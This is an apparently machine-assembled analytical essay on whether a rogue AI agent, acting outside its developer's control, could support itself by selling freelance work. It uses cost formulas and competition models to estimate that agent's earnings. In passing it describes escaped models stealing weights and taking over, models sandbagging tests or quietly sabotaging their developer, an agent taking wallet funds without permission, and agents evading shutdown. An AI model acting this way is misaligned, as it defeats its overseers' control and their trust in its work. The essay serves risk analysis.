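# Competition from AI developers' own products as a limit on what a rogue agent can earn by working

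## What a rogue agent would be selling, and against whom

A rogue AI agent is one that acts outside the control of its developer and any lawful operator, and must find its own money and computing. It could earn money by taking small remote jobs, such as fixing code or designing a poster, from clients who pay online. Since at least 2023, researchers have listed such work among the ways a rogue agent might support itself. But the companies that build AI models sell the same abilities openly, and a client who can buy from them may see little reason to pay an anonymous seller. That competition could hold down the agent's labor earnings, meaning what clients pay it for work, as distinct from money it gets through theft, fraud, trading or gifts.

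News reports in 2026 used "rogue" more loosely. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Humans had set the objective and the agents improvised the means, a pattern that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found across dozens of breaches. The July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. They ran code on machines that nobody had given them, but somebody else was paying for all of those machines. The model behind them stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could have shut them down. Agents in that position have no bills, and an agent needs income only if its operator has stopped paying or it never had an operator.

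### Why a rogue agent has bills to pay

Most software costs almost nothing to run one more time, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most current agents, cost roughly as much to run for the thousandth job as for the first. *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls them nearly unique in software for this reason. Every reply takes a large amount of calculation on specialised chips, which somebody has to rent or buy, power and cool.

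The model is the expensive part of an agent because it does most of the computing. The rest is scaffolding, an ordinary program that can run on a cheap server. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two work together, and its description is still a good guide. The scaffolding sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions, and the model replies with text that names the next action. The scaffolding carries out that action, for example by running code or opening a web page, then adds the result to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the job is done or the agent gets stuck.

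In those 2023 experiments the model sat behind an API, short for application programming interface: a connection through which a customer's program sends text to a company's servers and receives the model's answer, for a fee. Sellers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Agents get through a great many tokens because the model rereads the record at each step. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and each step adds 500 tokens. The final record is only about 10,000 tokens long, but the model will have read about 105,000 along the way. (Trimming the record, or a seller's discount on repeated text, brings that number down.)

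A rogue agent could buy tokens through an API, or it could rent chips and run a copy of a model. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for agents, lists both among the things a self-funding agent would spend its revenue on, along with the labor of more specialised agents. Running a copy requires the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. These might be leaked or stolen, or they might come from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

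The same 2023 paper introduced paid work into the study of these risks. It came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers wanted a threshold beyond which it becomes hard to put any bound on what a model might do, and they called it autonomous replication and adaptation. A system meets the threshold to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime"; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own parameters and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The definition doesn't require the system to steal its own parameters, because the researchers wanted it to apply even if someone else had already leaked them.

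Kinniment and colleagues built four agents out of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks that the researchers judged easier than surviving in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest, and the researchers concluded that the agents were far from the threshold. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. None of the twelve tasks had an agent sell any work. The closest was setting up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. So the definition included freelance income from the start, but as an assumption about what a capable enough agent could do. The researchers did not ask what the market would pay for that work.

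### The break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an agent would need to support itself. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. Such an agent must be able to work without real-time oversight, fund itself without a fixed sponsor, move or copy itself between hosts so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its methods as conditions change.

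A self-sovereign agent is not necessarily rogue. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue goals a developer gave them, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and they expect that some people may release such agents on purpose. Hyperdimensional allows for self-sovereign agents that work lawfully. Both self-sovereign and rogue agents have to cover their own costs.

Qu and colleagues arrange the path to self-sovereignty in four levels, and money comes in at the second, where an agent controls its own funds and its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

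$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\mathrm{inf}} + C_{\mathrm{tool}} + C_{\mathrm{cloud}} + C_{\mathrm{tx}} + C_{\mathrm{retry}}$$

On the left, $R$ is revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected value. The right-hand side is the agent's operating cost over the same period. In a diagram in the March 2026 draft by Qu and colleagues, an agent designs a poster for $5 in revenue and pays $0.75 in operating costs. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

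$C_{\text{inf}}$ is the cost of inference, or running the model. To make the poster, the agent has to read the client's brief, draft the wording, try some layouts and check the result, and each step takes at least one call to the model. This term includes most of the compute cost, which is the money spent on chips and power. Qu and colleagues cite a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its M2.5 model runs for about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. At that rate, 45 minutes of work would use up the whole 75 cents.

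$C_{\text{tool}}$ is the cost of outside services, perhaps an image generator for the poster's artwork. $C_{\text{cloud}}$ is the cost of the server that runs the scaffolding and stores the files. For a poster, the server cost should be tiny, but it depends on what the agent decides to rent. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large Amazon servers for a job that a server at $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. The agent's human operator asked for donations, but a rogue agent with no operator would be bankrupt after a similar mistake.

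$C_{\text{tx}}$ is the fee on each transfer of money. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent holds cryptocurrency, because it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. A flat fee takes a much larger share of a $5 job than of a $500 one. The formula has no separate term for a freelance marketplace's commission, which is simplest to subtract from revenue. If the marketplace keeps a tenth, a $5 poster brings in $4.50.

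$C_{\text{retry}}$ covers the cost of failures, such as a garbled image the agent has to generate again or a call to a service that returns an error. Failure can also reduce revenue, on the other side of the inequality, because a client who rejects the poster may not pay for it. If every attempt costs 75 cents and the client pays $5 only for an acceptable poster, the agent breaks even when 15 percent of its attempts succeed. If the price falls to $1, it needs 75 percent. The agent therefore has to be more reliable as the price falls, even if its running costs stay the same.

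The condition applies to expected revenue over a period, so an agent with reserves can survive a bad week. An agent that only breaks even has no money left to build reserves or pay for copies of itself.

It is hard to say whether any agent satisfies the inequality, and Qu and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about it within a month. In their March draft, they took existing benchmarks to indicate that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the April version, they removed that claim and wrote instead that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together. They also acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents do not currently exist.

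As of early November 2026, nobody has publicly documented a rogue agent that supported itself by selling work, though some cases sound close. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model used a crypto wallet without permission to pay fees on a test network. The tokens had little real value, and the model took them rather than earning them. In February 2026, the developers of a platform named Conway claimed to have built an AI that could pay for its own existence and reproduce. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* relays the claim from a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who adds that agents' abilities were still limited at the time and have advanced considerably since. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch*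 (2026), which covered Hayum's report on 4 November, presented such agents as the next big risk rather than a present one. The absence of a known case is only moderate evidence that none exists, since an agent working quietly under a borrowed human name might never make the news.

### The rivals for the client's money

Suppose, then, that a capable rogue agent does exist and offers to make the poster for $5. The client has other places to go.

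The most obvious competitor is the company that developed the model. It sells API access, which suits clients who can write or commission software, and a monthly chatbot subscription, which suits everyone else. Increasingly, it also sells agent products, which package the model with scaffolding and tools. The customer states a goal in ordinary language and the product works through the steps. A client with a subscription can type in a poster brief and have a draft in minutes. If something goes wrong, the client has a contract with a named company that has a legal address.

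A rogue agent would also compete with lawful hosts of open-weight models, which download the parameters, run the model on their own or rented servers and sell access, usually by the token. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training the model, and because several can offer an identical model, they compete mainly on price and service. This matters particularly for a rogue agent that runs on an open-weight model, since any host can start selling the same model within hours.

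The remaining rivals are people and companies that use these products to do work for others, such as freelance designers, agencies and small software firms. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to put pressure on human freelancers, because agents can work around the clock and copy themselves cheaply, and they think remote software work is especially exposed. But they are comparing agents with humans who work more or less unaided, and freelancers can run agents too. Qu and colleagues themselves mention people who were already trying to automate freelance work with OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. Such a seller pays about the same for tokens as anyone else and, unlike the rogue agent, has a verifiable name, a record of past jobs and somebody to hold responsible.

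The poster brings in net receipts of $5 and costs 75 cents to produce, so its markup (net receipts minus operating cost, as a share of that cost) is about 570 percent. No client will knowingly pay much more than the money and effort that the best alternative would take, and here the alternatives run on the same kind of model, at token prices that the client can look up. The agent consists of a model, which a developer or a host sells to anybody with a payment card, and a scaffolding program, which comes bundled with an agent product. The client can buy both, which leaves the question of what else the agent has to sell. Existing work on self-funding agents mostly passes over this question. Qu and colleagues answer five objections to their forecast, the closest of which is that running costs may exceed revenue. They reply that costs are falling and that an agent need only be profitable in a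 narrow field or for part of the time. They do not consider that costs are falling for the agent's competitors too.

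## The case that competition leaves almost nothing to earn

Dean W. Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects some self-sovereign agents to take gig work on platforms such as Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which offers small tasks for small sums. But he suspects that competition will push pay down until the work is "subsistence" labor. An agent at subsistence would just meet the break-even condition. Ball assumes agents would prefer better-paid work, including crime, if they could find it.

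Ball offers this as a guess. He calls it deeply unclear how large the labor market for such agents will be, and he doesn't work through the economics. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complained that people who fear self-replicating models rarely analyse the economics behind the idea. The reasoning that would support Ball's guess is fairly standard. Clients can do the job themselves with an official product, meaning one that a developer or lawful host sells openly, and other sellers can offer to do it for less. Both push down the price a rogue agent can charge.

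### The most a client will pay

Suppose the client who wants a $5 poster could make one with an official product for $1 in fees. She might still pay the $5, because using the product takes time: she has to describe what she wants, look at drafts and ask for changes. Hiring the agent takes time too, since she has to post the job, answer questions and check the result. And she is dealing with a stranger, who might take her deposit and vanish. She hires the agent only if

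$$p + h + d \leq A + s$$

Here $p$ is the agent's price and $h$ is the client's effort in managing the agent, valued in dollars. The anonymity discount, $d$, is the amount by which the client marks down a seller with no verifiable identity, record or legal liability. $A$ is the fee for the official product, and $s$ is the effort of using it.

The anonymity discount can be estimated by multiplying the chance of harm by the loss it would cause. A client who sees a 5 percent chance that the seller will misuse her password and do $100 of damage should want about $5 off. She should want the discount even if the agent would never misuse her password, because she can't know that.

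Moving everything except the price to the right gives the price ceiling, the most the client will pay:

$$p \leq A + (s - h) - d$$

Subtracting the agent's operating cost for the job, $k$, gives the largest margin it can make, in dollars:

$$\text{margin} = (A - k) + (s - h) - d$$

If the agent buys tokens at the same prices as everyone else, $k$ should be close to $A$, and the first bracket is close to zero. The agent's margin is then the effort it saves the client, minus her distrust. It earns nothing extra for being able to design a poster or write code, because the client can buy that ability for about the same price.

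Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shop owner who values her time at $40 an hour wants a short program to sort her orders. With the official product, she would pay $3 in fees and spend half an hour working, so $A$ is $3 and $s$ is $20. Managing the agent would take her 15 minutes, so $h$ is $10, and she wants $5 off for dealing with a stranger. The most she would pay the agent is therefore $8. The agent's operating cost is $3.50, so it can make a profit of up to $4.50, a markup of about 129 percent.

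If the developer improves its product so that she needs 21 minutes with it instead of 30, $s$ falls to $14 and the ceiling to $2. The agent spends more than that on the job, so there is no sale. Saving her seven minutes would already have been enough to eliminate the agent's margin.

One might reply that better models also make the agent easier to manage. They probably do, but that doesn't rescue the margin. If $s$ and $h$ both fall by half, the difference between them falls by half as well, from $10 to $5, while the anonymity discount stays where it was. The ceiling is then $3, still below the agent's cost. (Distrust could even grow as models improve, since a more capable stranger can do more damage with a password.)

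A client who already subscribes to an AI developer's product is harder to sell to, because she pays nothing extra for a job that fits within her monthly allowance. The table compares these cases.

| Case | $A$ | $s$ | $h$ | $d$ | Price ceiling | Margin if $k$ = $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $3 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $8 | $4.50 |
| Official product takes less effort | $3 | $14 | $10 | $5 | $2 | no sale |
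| Product and agent both take half the effort | $3 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $3 | no sale |
| Client already has a subscription | $0 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $1.50 |

Clients differ in their $s$. Someone who finds AI products baffling might have an $s$ of $60 and remain a good customer for years. If the argument is right, the pool of worthwhile clients will shrink gradually as official products get easier to use, and developers will keep working to shrink it because they want those clients for themselves.

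### Having a good model is not an advantage if everyone has a better one

These sums assume that the agent's work is as good as the official product's. A rogue agent may well be running a worse model, and what it can earn depends on how its model compares with the models other people use.

Anyone who had sole access in 2011 to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could probably have become rich. Its closest competitors would have been Markov chain models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in some sample of text. But a business built on GPT-3 today would fail quickly, because nobody needs to pay for writing of that quality any more. Anyone with the same idea could run Claude Opus 5, or Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models.

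If the agent used a weaker model, the shop owner would have to check its work more carefully, which raises $h$, and the agent would fail more often before getting it right, which raises $k$. If the extra checking costs her $4 of time and the extra attempts cost the agent $1.50, the ceiling falls from $8 to $4 while the agent's cost rises from $3.50 to $5. The agent then loses the sale, even though the official product hasn't changed.

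An agent that starts out with a stolen copy of the best model avoids this problem only until the developer releases the next one. After that it has to improve its own model, steal again or fall behind. Improving a model takes a lot of computing, and lawful developers have far more GPUs, the chips that run and train most AI models. The agent also has to compete for chips with everyone else who wants them, including companies and governments with much more money. (What it would cost an agent to host its own model is a separate matter.)

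This argument is compatible with rogue agents being very hard to get rid of. An agent might rent GPUs from companies that barely check their customers, spread itself over dozens of independent groups of machines and survive a determined search. It still probably couldn't compete commercially with lawful companies that had many times its computing power, unless governments or developers held those companies back. Hiding may also reduce its earnings, since an agent that keeps changing its name to avoid detection can't build a track record with clients.

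### Rival sellers

Many clients will never think of using an official product. Suppose the shop owner is one of them. She has always hired freelancers for this sort of work, and the program is worth $40 to her. The $8 ceiling no longer applies, and a lone agent could charge her close to $40.

But it won't be alone for long. Suppose a second agent offers the same program, also at a cost of $3.50. If the first asks for $30, the second can win the job by asking for $29, and the first is then better off asking for $28 than losing the job. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches $3.50, where the winner breaks even, so two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

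Bertrand's result depends on strict conditions. The sellers must have the same costs, and the client must regard their work as interchangeable, compare prices and choose the lowest. Economists call such work commoditized. Each seller must also be able to take on all the work it is offered. Human freelancers usually can't, and a client whose favourite programmer is busy may have to pay more for another. An agent can start another copy of itself whenever it can pay for the computing, so in this respect AI labor fits Bertrand's assumptions better than human labor does.

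Clients may not compare prices carefully, in which case every seller can keep charging $20. The profit of $16.50 a job will then attract new sellers, which economists call free entry. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each bid costs 50 cents in tokens, for reading the advertisement and writing a proposal, and that clients pick a bidder at random. With 10 bidders, each bid brings in $1.65 on average, so more sellers join until there are 33 and the average bid brings in only the 50 cents it costs. The client still pays $20, but the sellers have together spent the whole profit on bidding.

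Agents that copy themselves would compete with each other. The essay *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* tells a parable about a coding agent whose creator gives it $50 and walks away. Its first job pays $40 and uses up $30 in API fees, so a price cut of a quarter would have wiped out the profit. When its balance passes $150, it makes a copy, which makes more copies, and one of its descendants discovers that bidding below the usual rate wins more work. Six months later there are thousands of agents, the freelance platforms are saturated and margins are "razor thin". The essay doesn't present this as a forecast, so the six months is no guide to how quickly prices would fall.

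Lawful companies would probably take most of the profit before rogue agents could. An agent that can earn more than it costs to run is useful to a company well before it can also escape, hide and buy its own compute. The company can use the profit to rent more chips and run more agents, and it and its competitors have a reason to keep adding agents as long as each extra one makes money. This expansion lowers the price of AI services and can raise the price of compute, since all the companies need chips. It continues until an agent's work sells for no more than the compute it uses. A rogue agent that started work then would find little profit left. It would have a better chance if a sudden advance gave it an ability that no company was using yet.

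Buyers also trust lawful sellers more, so a rogue agent may earn even less than the "subsistence" Ball describes. Suppose a freelancer with a verified name offers the shop owner the same program. She wants $1 off for the risk of dealing with him and $5 off for the risk of dealing with the agent, so the agent has to charge at least $4 less than he does to win the job. If competition has driven his price down to $3.50, the agent would have to pay her 50 cents to take the program. It would therefore make no sales, even if its costs were the same as his.

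The agent can still earn something because the freelancer has to be paid for his time. If he spends a few minutes on each job and so charges $10, the agent can charge up to $6 and keep $2.50. Its income therefore depends partly on how much human time lawful sellers still put into each job, and they have good reason to reduce that time.

### Labor at the price of compute

Economists who study AI workers have reached similar conclusions in more formal models. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, imagine an economy in which any firm can turn computing power into AI agents. Each agent uses one unit of compute and attempts one job. The job contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent solves it if the difficulty is below its own level of knowledge, $z_{\mathrm{AI}}$. An agent with a knowledge of 0.85 therefore succeeds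 85 percent of the time. A finished job is worth 1 and a failed one is worth nothing, so a firm that rents compute at a price of $r$ and lets an agent work by itself expects a profit of

$$\Pi = z_{\mathrm{AI}} - r$$

If $r$ were 0.60, each agent would bring in 0.25 more than it cost. Every firm would try to rent more compute, and their bidding would raise the rent to 0.85, where there is no profit left. A rogue agent that rents its compute is in the same position as one of these firms, so everything it earns goes to whoever owns the chips.

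In the model, the rent rises to the value of the work instead of AI prices falling to the cost of chips and electricity, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than all the people and AI agents together can do. They also define equilibrium as a market in which firms make zero profit, and they assume that firms are identical, have no fixed costs and have equal access to the same AI. So the model shows who would get the money in a market that competitive, but it isn't evidence that the real market for AI labor is like that.

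Some of the value that AI produces goes to the owners of compute, and some goes to people who know things the AI doesn't. In one example from Ide and Talamàs, the AI can solve 42.5% of problems, and answering a request for help takes half of a person's available time. Someone who could solve every problem would produce 1 unit of output by working alone. By supervising about three and a half AI agents and helping them when they get stuck, she earns 2 units, even after paying rent on their compute. She can earn this because her knowledge is scarce. A rogue agent running a widely available model has no comparably scarce knowledge to sell.

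Ide and Talamàs also give a reason to expect AI models to become commoditized. The same chips can run any model, so their owners and renters will tend to use them for the best one. In their analysis, if several models need similar amounts of compute, only the most advanced stays in use. A weaker model survives only if it is much cheaper to run. This is the same as the GPT-3 argument, except that it leaves room for small, efficient models, which a rogue agent might be able to exploit.

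The evidence cited for buyers switching between models is a 2024 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Most of the large companies surveyed said they were designing their software so that changing models took little more than changing an API. This supports the idea that developers compete with each other, but it is much weaker evidence about a shop owner choosing between freelancers, because she has no such software and may never have compared two models.

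The model assumes that everyone can see exactly how much everyone else knows and that nobody worries about fraud. This simplification favours the rogue agent because it makes the anonymity discount described earlier zero, but the agent still makes no profit.

The economist Robin Hanson had already applied similar reasoning to minds that can be copied. *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world full of emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. If an emulated accountant can earn more than it costs to run another copy of her, somebody will run another copy. Competition between the copies then lowers wages until they roughly cover the cost of hardware and energy. Hanson assumes competitive markets, fairly light regulation, and enough emulations willing to work for so little. A few are enough, because their copies can fill all the jobs. His conclusion extends easily to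 AI agents, which can already be copied cheaply, but the book is a thought experiment about a technology that doesn't exist, so it supports the case only through its logic.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He concludes that in the long run a person's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If $2 of compute could do an hour of bookkeeping as well as a person, a bookkeeper could charge only about $2 an hour, because a client who was asked for more would use the computer. A rogue agent could also charge about $2, but it would have to spend about $2 on compute to do the work.

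That argument depends mainly on the assumption that compute can replace the whole job. In the shop owner's case, compute replaced only part of the job. She still had to spend 30 minutes with the official product or 15 minutes with the agent, and all of the agent's profit came from that difference. Where a job still takes somebody's time, its price can stay well above the cost of the compute, and a seller that needs less of that time than its rivals can keep some of the difference.

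## The case that a rogue agent could still earn

Competition has to be close to complete before it removes all profit, and it might fall short for several reasons. The comments on *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (Gloor, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, list a few of them. One commenter had argued that the first AIs slightly smarter than humans would be fairly safe, because they would have no bodies or legal rights and people could unplug them. Another replied that an AI might copy itself out of its developer's computers and gain power by acquiring money. But anyone making this argument has to explain "why there is free energy to be grabbed", meaning profit that nobody else has already taken.

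The reply offers three explanations. AI companies refuse some kinds of work, such as cybercrime and pornography, and can't stop others from doing it. Official prices might be well above the cost of inference, because developers don't compete fiercely enough and have to recover training costs, which an escaped model doesn't have to do. And a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might work poorly for the developer and produce more if it worked for itself. The commenter gives each explanation only a sentence or two, and expects the agent to still have little money compared with the leading AI companies.

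When a client wants work that no official product will do, the product's fee, $A$, and the effort of using it, $s$, don't limit what the agent can charge. Her next-best option is another willing seller, so the agent's price ceiling depends on that seller's price and how much she trusts the seller. These sellers include criminals and other rogue agents, who can undercut the agent as Bertrand described.

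High official prices help only an agent that runs its own copy of a model. In the earlier example, the shop owner could pay $3 for the official product, and the agent spent $3.50 on the job because it bought tokens at the same prices as everyone else. Suppose the compute behind the official product costs $1, and an agent that rents chips can do the job for $1.50, including its other expenses. Its profit would rise from $4.50 to $6.50. It would still make 50 cents even after the improvement to the official product that cut the price ceiling to $2.

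The developer could respond by cutting its fee to $1.20, which would still cover its compute. The ceiling would then drop to 20 cents, and the agent would lose the sale. A developer probably wouldn't cut its prices because of a few rogue agents, but it might well do so to compete with another developer.

### What an escaped model is worth

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) contains the largest sums in this debate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Mark Xu wrote the essay from interviews with Carl Shulman, and it begins with a story they consider shaky. In the story, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars creating an AGI called Alice, which uploads a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha bears an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making its own copy do what Alpha wants.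 The escaped copy avoids this cost, so it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. Even if his fortune doubled every year relative to the fund's, he would need 13 years to catch up. A commenter, Hoagy, calculated that he would need 189 years if he earned 10 percent a year and the fund earned 5 percent (the exact answer is 198). Hoagy added that the employee's fortune could grow much faster if he managed other people's money, but an anonymous AI might find it hard to get people to hand over theirs.

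But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and could sell them to another fund. Xu and Shulman suggest that he takes with him closer to 10 percent of the fund's value than the 0.01 percent in his bank account. Similarly, Alice has its own weights (the model's parameters), and much of Alpha's future revenue depends on them.

They then estimate what the weights would be worth to Beta, a company that wants to enter a market where Alpha has a monopoly. They assume that the monopoly's future profits are worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, or one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition halves those profits, and that Beta expects to win between 10 and 50 percent of the market. Beta might lose customers who prefer Alpha's better-known brand or distrust a rogue AGI. It might also have advantages, such as being in a country where Alpha can't sell.

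Xu and Shulman conclude from these assumptions that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure is right, because half of $1 trillion is $500 billion, and a tenth of that is $50 billion. The upper figure seems too high. Half of $3 trillion is $1.5 trillion, but Beta would win at most half of that, or $750 billion.

The assumption that competition only halves profits matters more. Ben Pace objected in the comments that competition between two firms can often cut profits by much more than half, for the reason Bertrand gave. Xu replied that he really wasn't sure how this would play out, and that he had looked briefly for data on what happens when a monopoly ends but hadn't found any.

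If Pace is right and the two models are interchangeable, Beta's profits would be close to zero. Beta could earn more under the milder form of competition that the French mathematician Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each company decides how much to produce, for example by choosing how many chips to install, and the price then settles at the level that sells everything they produce. In the simplest version, the companies have equal costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Each of $n$ sellers then makes $4/(n+1)^2$ of a monopolist's profit, and the gap between price and cost is $2/(n+1)$ of a monopolist's gap. The table shows the results for a monopoly worth $1 trillion that charges $10 above cost for a typical job.

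| Number of sellers | Value of each seller's profits | Price above cost, per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $10.00 |
| 2 | $444 billion | $6.67 |
| 4 | $160 billion | $4.00 |
| 6 | $82 billion | $2.86 |
| 11 | $28 billion | $1.67 |

So a model could still be worth billions in a crowded market, but only to a company that didn't have one as good. Several developers now sell models that can do much the same work. To each of them, Alice would be worth only the improvement over the developer's own model, and only until the developer's next release. A company with no model can download an open-weight one for free.

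Xu and Shulman's own reasoning gives some grounds to expect this. They quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to show that the market for AGI would be huge. He argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AGI that could only transform the world. That is a good reason to expect heavy investment, but it also suggests that Alice would have competitors not far behind.

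Beta also can't be sure it is the only buyer. Alice could sell another copy of its weights to a third company the next day, and Beta would have nobody to sue. If Beta expects this, it will offer much less.

If Beta bought Alice's weights, it would be paying for the ability to run as many copies of Alice as it had chips for and to sell their work to all of its customers. An agent that sells its own labor makes money only on the jobs it does itself. If it did 100 jobs a day at $1.67 above cost, as in the last row of the table, it would make about $61,000 a year, before any anonymity discount.

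Alice could also work for Beta for a share of the revenue. Beta would supply the chips, the customers and a legal name, so the customers would have no reason to demand a discount for dealing with an anonymous seller. This is probably the best way to adapt Xu and Shulman's argument to labor earnings. Alice's share would still depend on how easily Beta could replace Alice with another model. Beta would also take a serious legal risk by knowingly hiring a stolen model.

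Other commenters thought Xu and Shulman had underestimated Alice. Donald Hobson objected to comparing the two sides by their resources at all, since Alice might sabotage Alpha or steal from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed, and compared Alice to conquistadors such as Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered populations far larger than their own forces. They may be right about how an AI could gain power, but an agent that can take what it needs doesn't have to earn money by working for clients.

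### Narrow or occasional profit

A commenter called Pattern argued that an AI that can do many kinds of work can sell in many markets, and competition may be weaker in some than in others. Qu and colleagues similarly reply that profit in a narrow field, or for part of the time, is enough. They accept that costs are a real obstacle for now, but an agent could look for a few profitable tasks and stop working when there are none.

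Stopping work costs an agent very little. A human freelancer has to eat and pay rent during a bad month, whereas an agent that isn't running its model pays only to store its files and perhaps to keep a small server going. Suppose a job costs the agent $3.50. On nine days out of ten, competition keeps the price at $3, and on the tenth, a rush of orders raises it to $6. The average price is $3.30, so an agent that did the same number of jobs every day would lose money. An agent that did 20 jobs on the tenth day and none on the others would make $50. If its server cost 20 cents a day, it would have $48 left.

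An agent could therefore cover its costs in a market where the average job loses money. The same reasoning applies to unusual work. A task that brings in $200 a month isn't worth a software company's attention, but it might be enough to keep an agent running.

The weakness of this argument is that official products are general. Anyone with a chatbot subscription can ask for old knitting patterns to be turned into spreadsheets, even if no developer has noticed that some people want this. The agent needs a task that is both obscure and awkward to do with an official product. Lawful freelancers can be selective too, and some of them will offer to do the work on the day when the price is $6.

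Qu and colleagues expect profitable niches to fade as platforms change their rules, so they describe an agent that monitors its profits and bans, tries new methods, and goes back to the old ones if the new ones fail. They concede that switching methods can make an agent worse at things it could already do. Most existing agents that hold their own cryptocurrency depend on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies that people mostly buy to speculate), and a change in a platform's policy could ruin these agents.

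Qu and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but doesn't rule them out. Ball could agree, because an agent that earns just enough to cover its costs can keep running. To show that an agent could earn much more than it needs, Qu and colleagues would have to show that the profitable niches are large or numerous, which they don't try to do.

### Whether a model would work harder for itself

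The claim that a misaligned model would be more productive working for itself comes from an analogy with human companies. An employer who can't watch her employees closely may get less work than she pays for, because employees gain little from extra effort. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A self-employed person keeps what she earns, so she has more reason to work hard.

Kokotajlo suggested a more extreme version in his reply to Xu and Shulman. The copy of Alice that stayed at Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans, and Alpha might be unable to make it work fully for the company, however much money Alpha spent. Alpha's precautions could also slow it down.

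To test whether a model works harder for itself, one could give the same model the same jobs and tools in every run, but let it keep the payment and spend it freely in only half of them. In the other half, the developer would keep the payment. If the claim is right, the model should finish more jobs to the client's satisfaction, or use fewer tokens on each, when it keeps the money. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would need careful design, since a model might respond to the wording of its instructions rather than to the money.

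There is some evidence that models can hold back. In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in December 2024, several models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to them losing the skill. But those models had a specific reason to fail a specific test, so we can infer little from the result about whether a model does worse work on a customer's poster because the money goes to its developer. If anything, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried too hard.

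Developers also have ways to detect and reduce withheld effort. If brief training on examples of good work greatly improves a model's results, the model probably had the ability all along. A model that kept doing poor work would sell badly, so its developer would have good reason to retrain or replace it.

Even if an escaped model worked harder for itself than for its developer, it might gain no advantage in the market. Suppose it completes 70 percent of jobs for its developer and 90 percent for itself. If another developer sells a model that completes 90 percent, clients have no reason to prefer the rogue agent. The extra effort is an advantage only if every official product also performs below its ability, or if the escaped model is otherwise better than all of them.

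An agent that works for itself still has a client, and the principal-agent problem is now between them. The agent wants to be paid, which isn't the same as wanting the client's program to work. It has a reason to do careless work if it can get paid anyway, and to misuse the client's password if that earns more. The misalignment that supposedly makes the agent productive also gives clients good reason to distrust it, so the anonymity discount could grow.

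The value of working harder depends on what it saves. If the agent needed a fifth less compute and other services for the shop owner's program, its cost would fall from $3.50 to $2.80, and it would gain 70 cents. If its work were reliable enough to cut the time she spent managing it from 15 minutes to 9, the cost of her effort would fall from $10 to $6, and the price ceiling would rise by $4. So if working for itself makes an agent much richer, it will probably be because clients have less checking to do.

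### Where the two cases disagree

Both sides can accept the formula for the price ceiling and agree that the agent's margin is this ceiling minus its operating cost, $k$. They disagree about how large the terms are.

| Disagreement | Term | What would help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much effort official products take to use | $s$ | Many clients go on finding them difficult |
| How much supervision the agent needs | $h$ | It works more reliably than its rivals |
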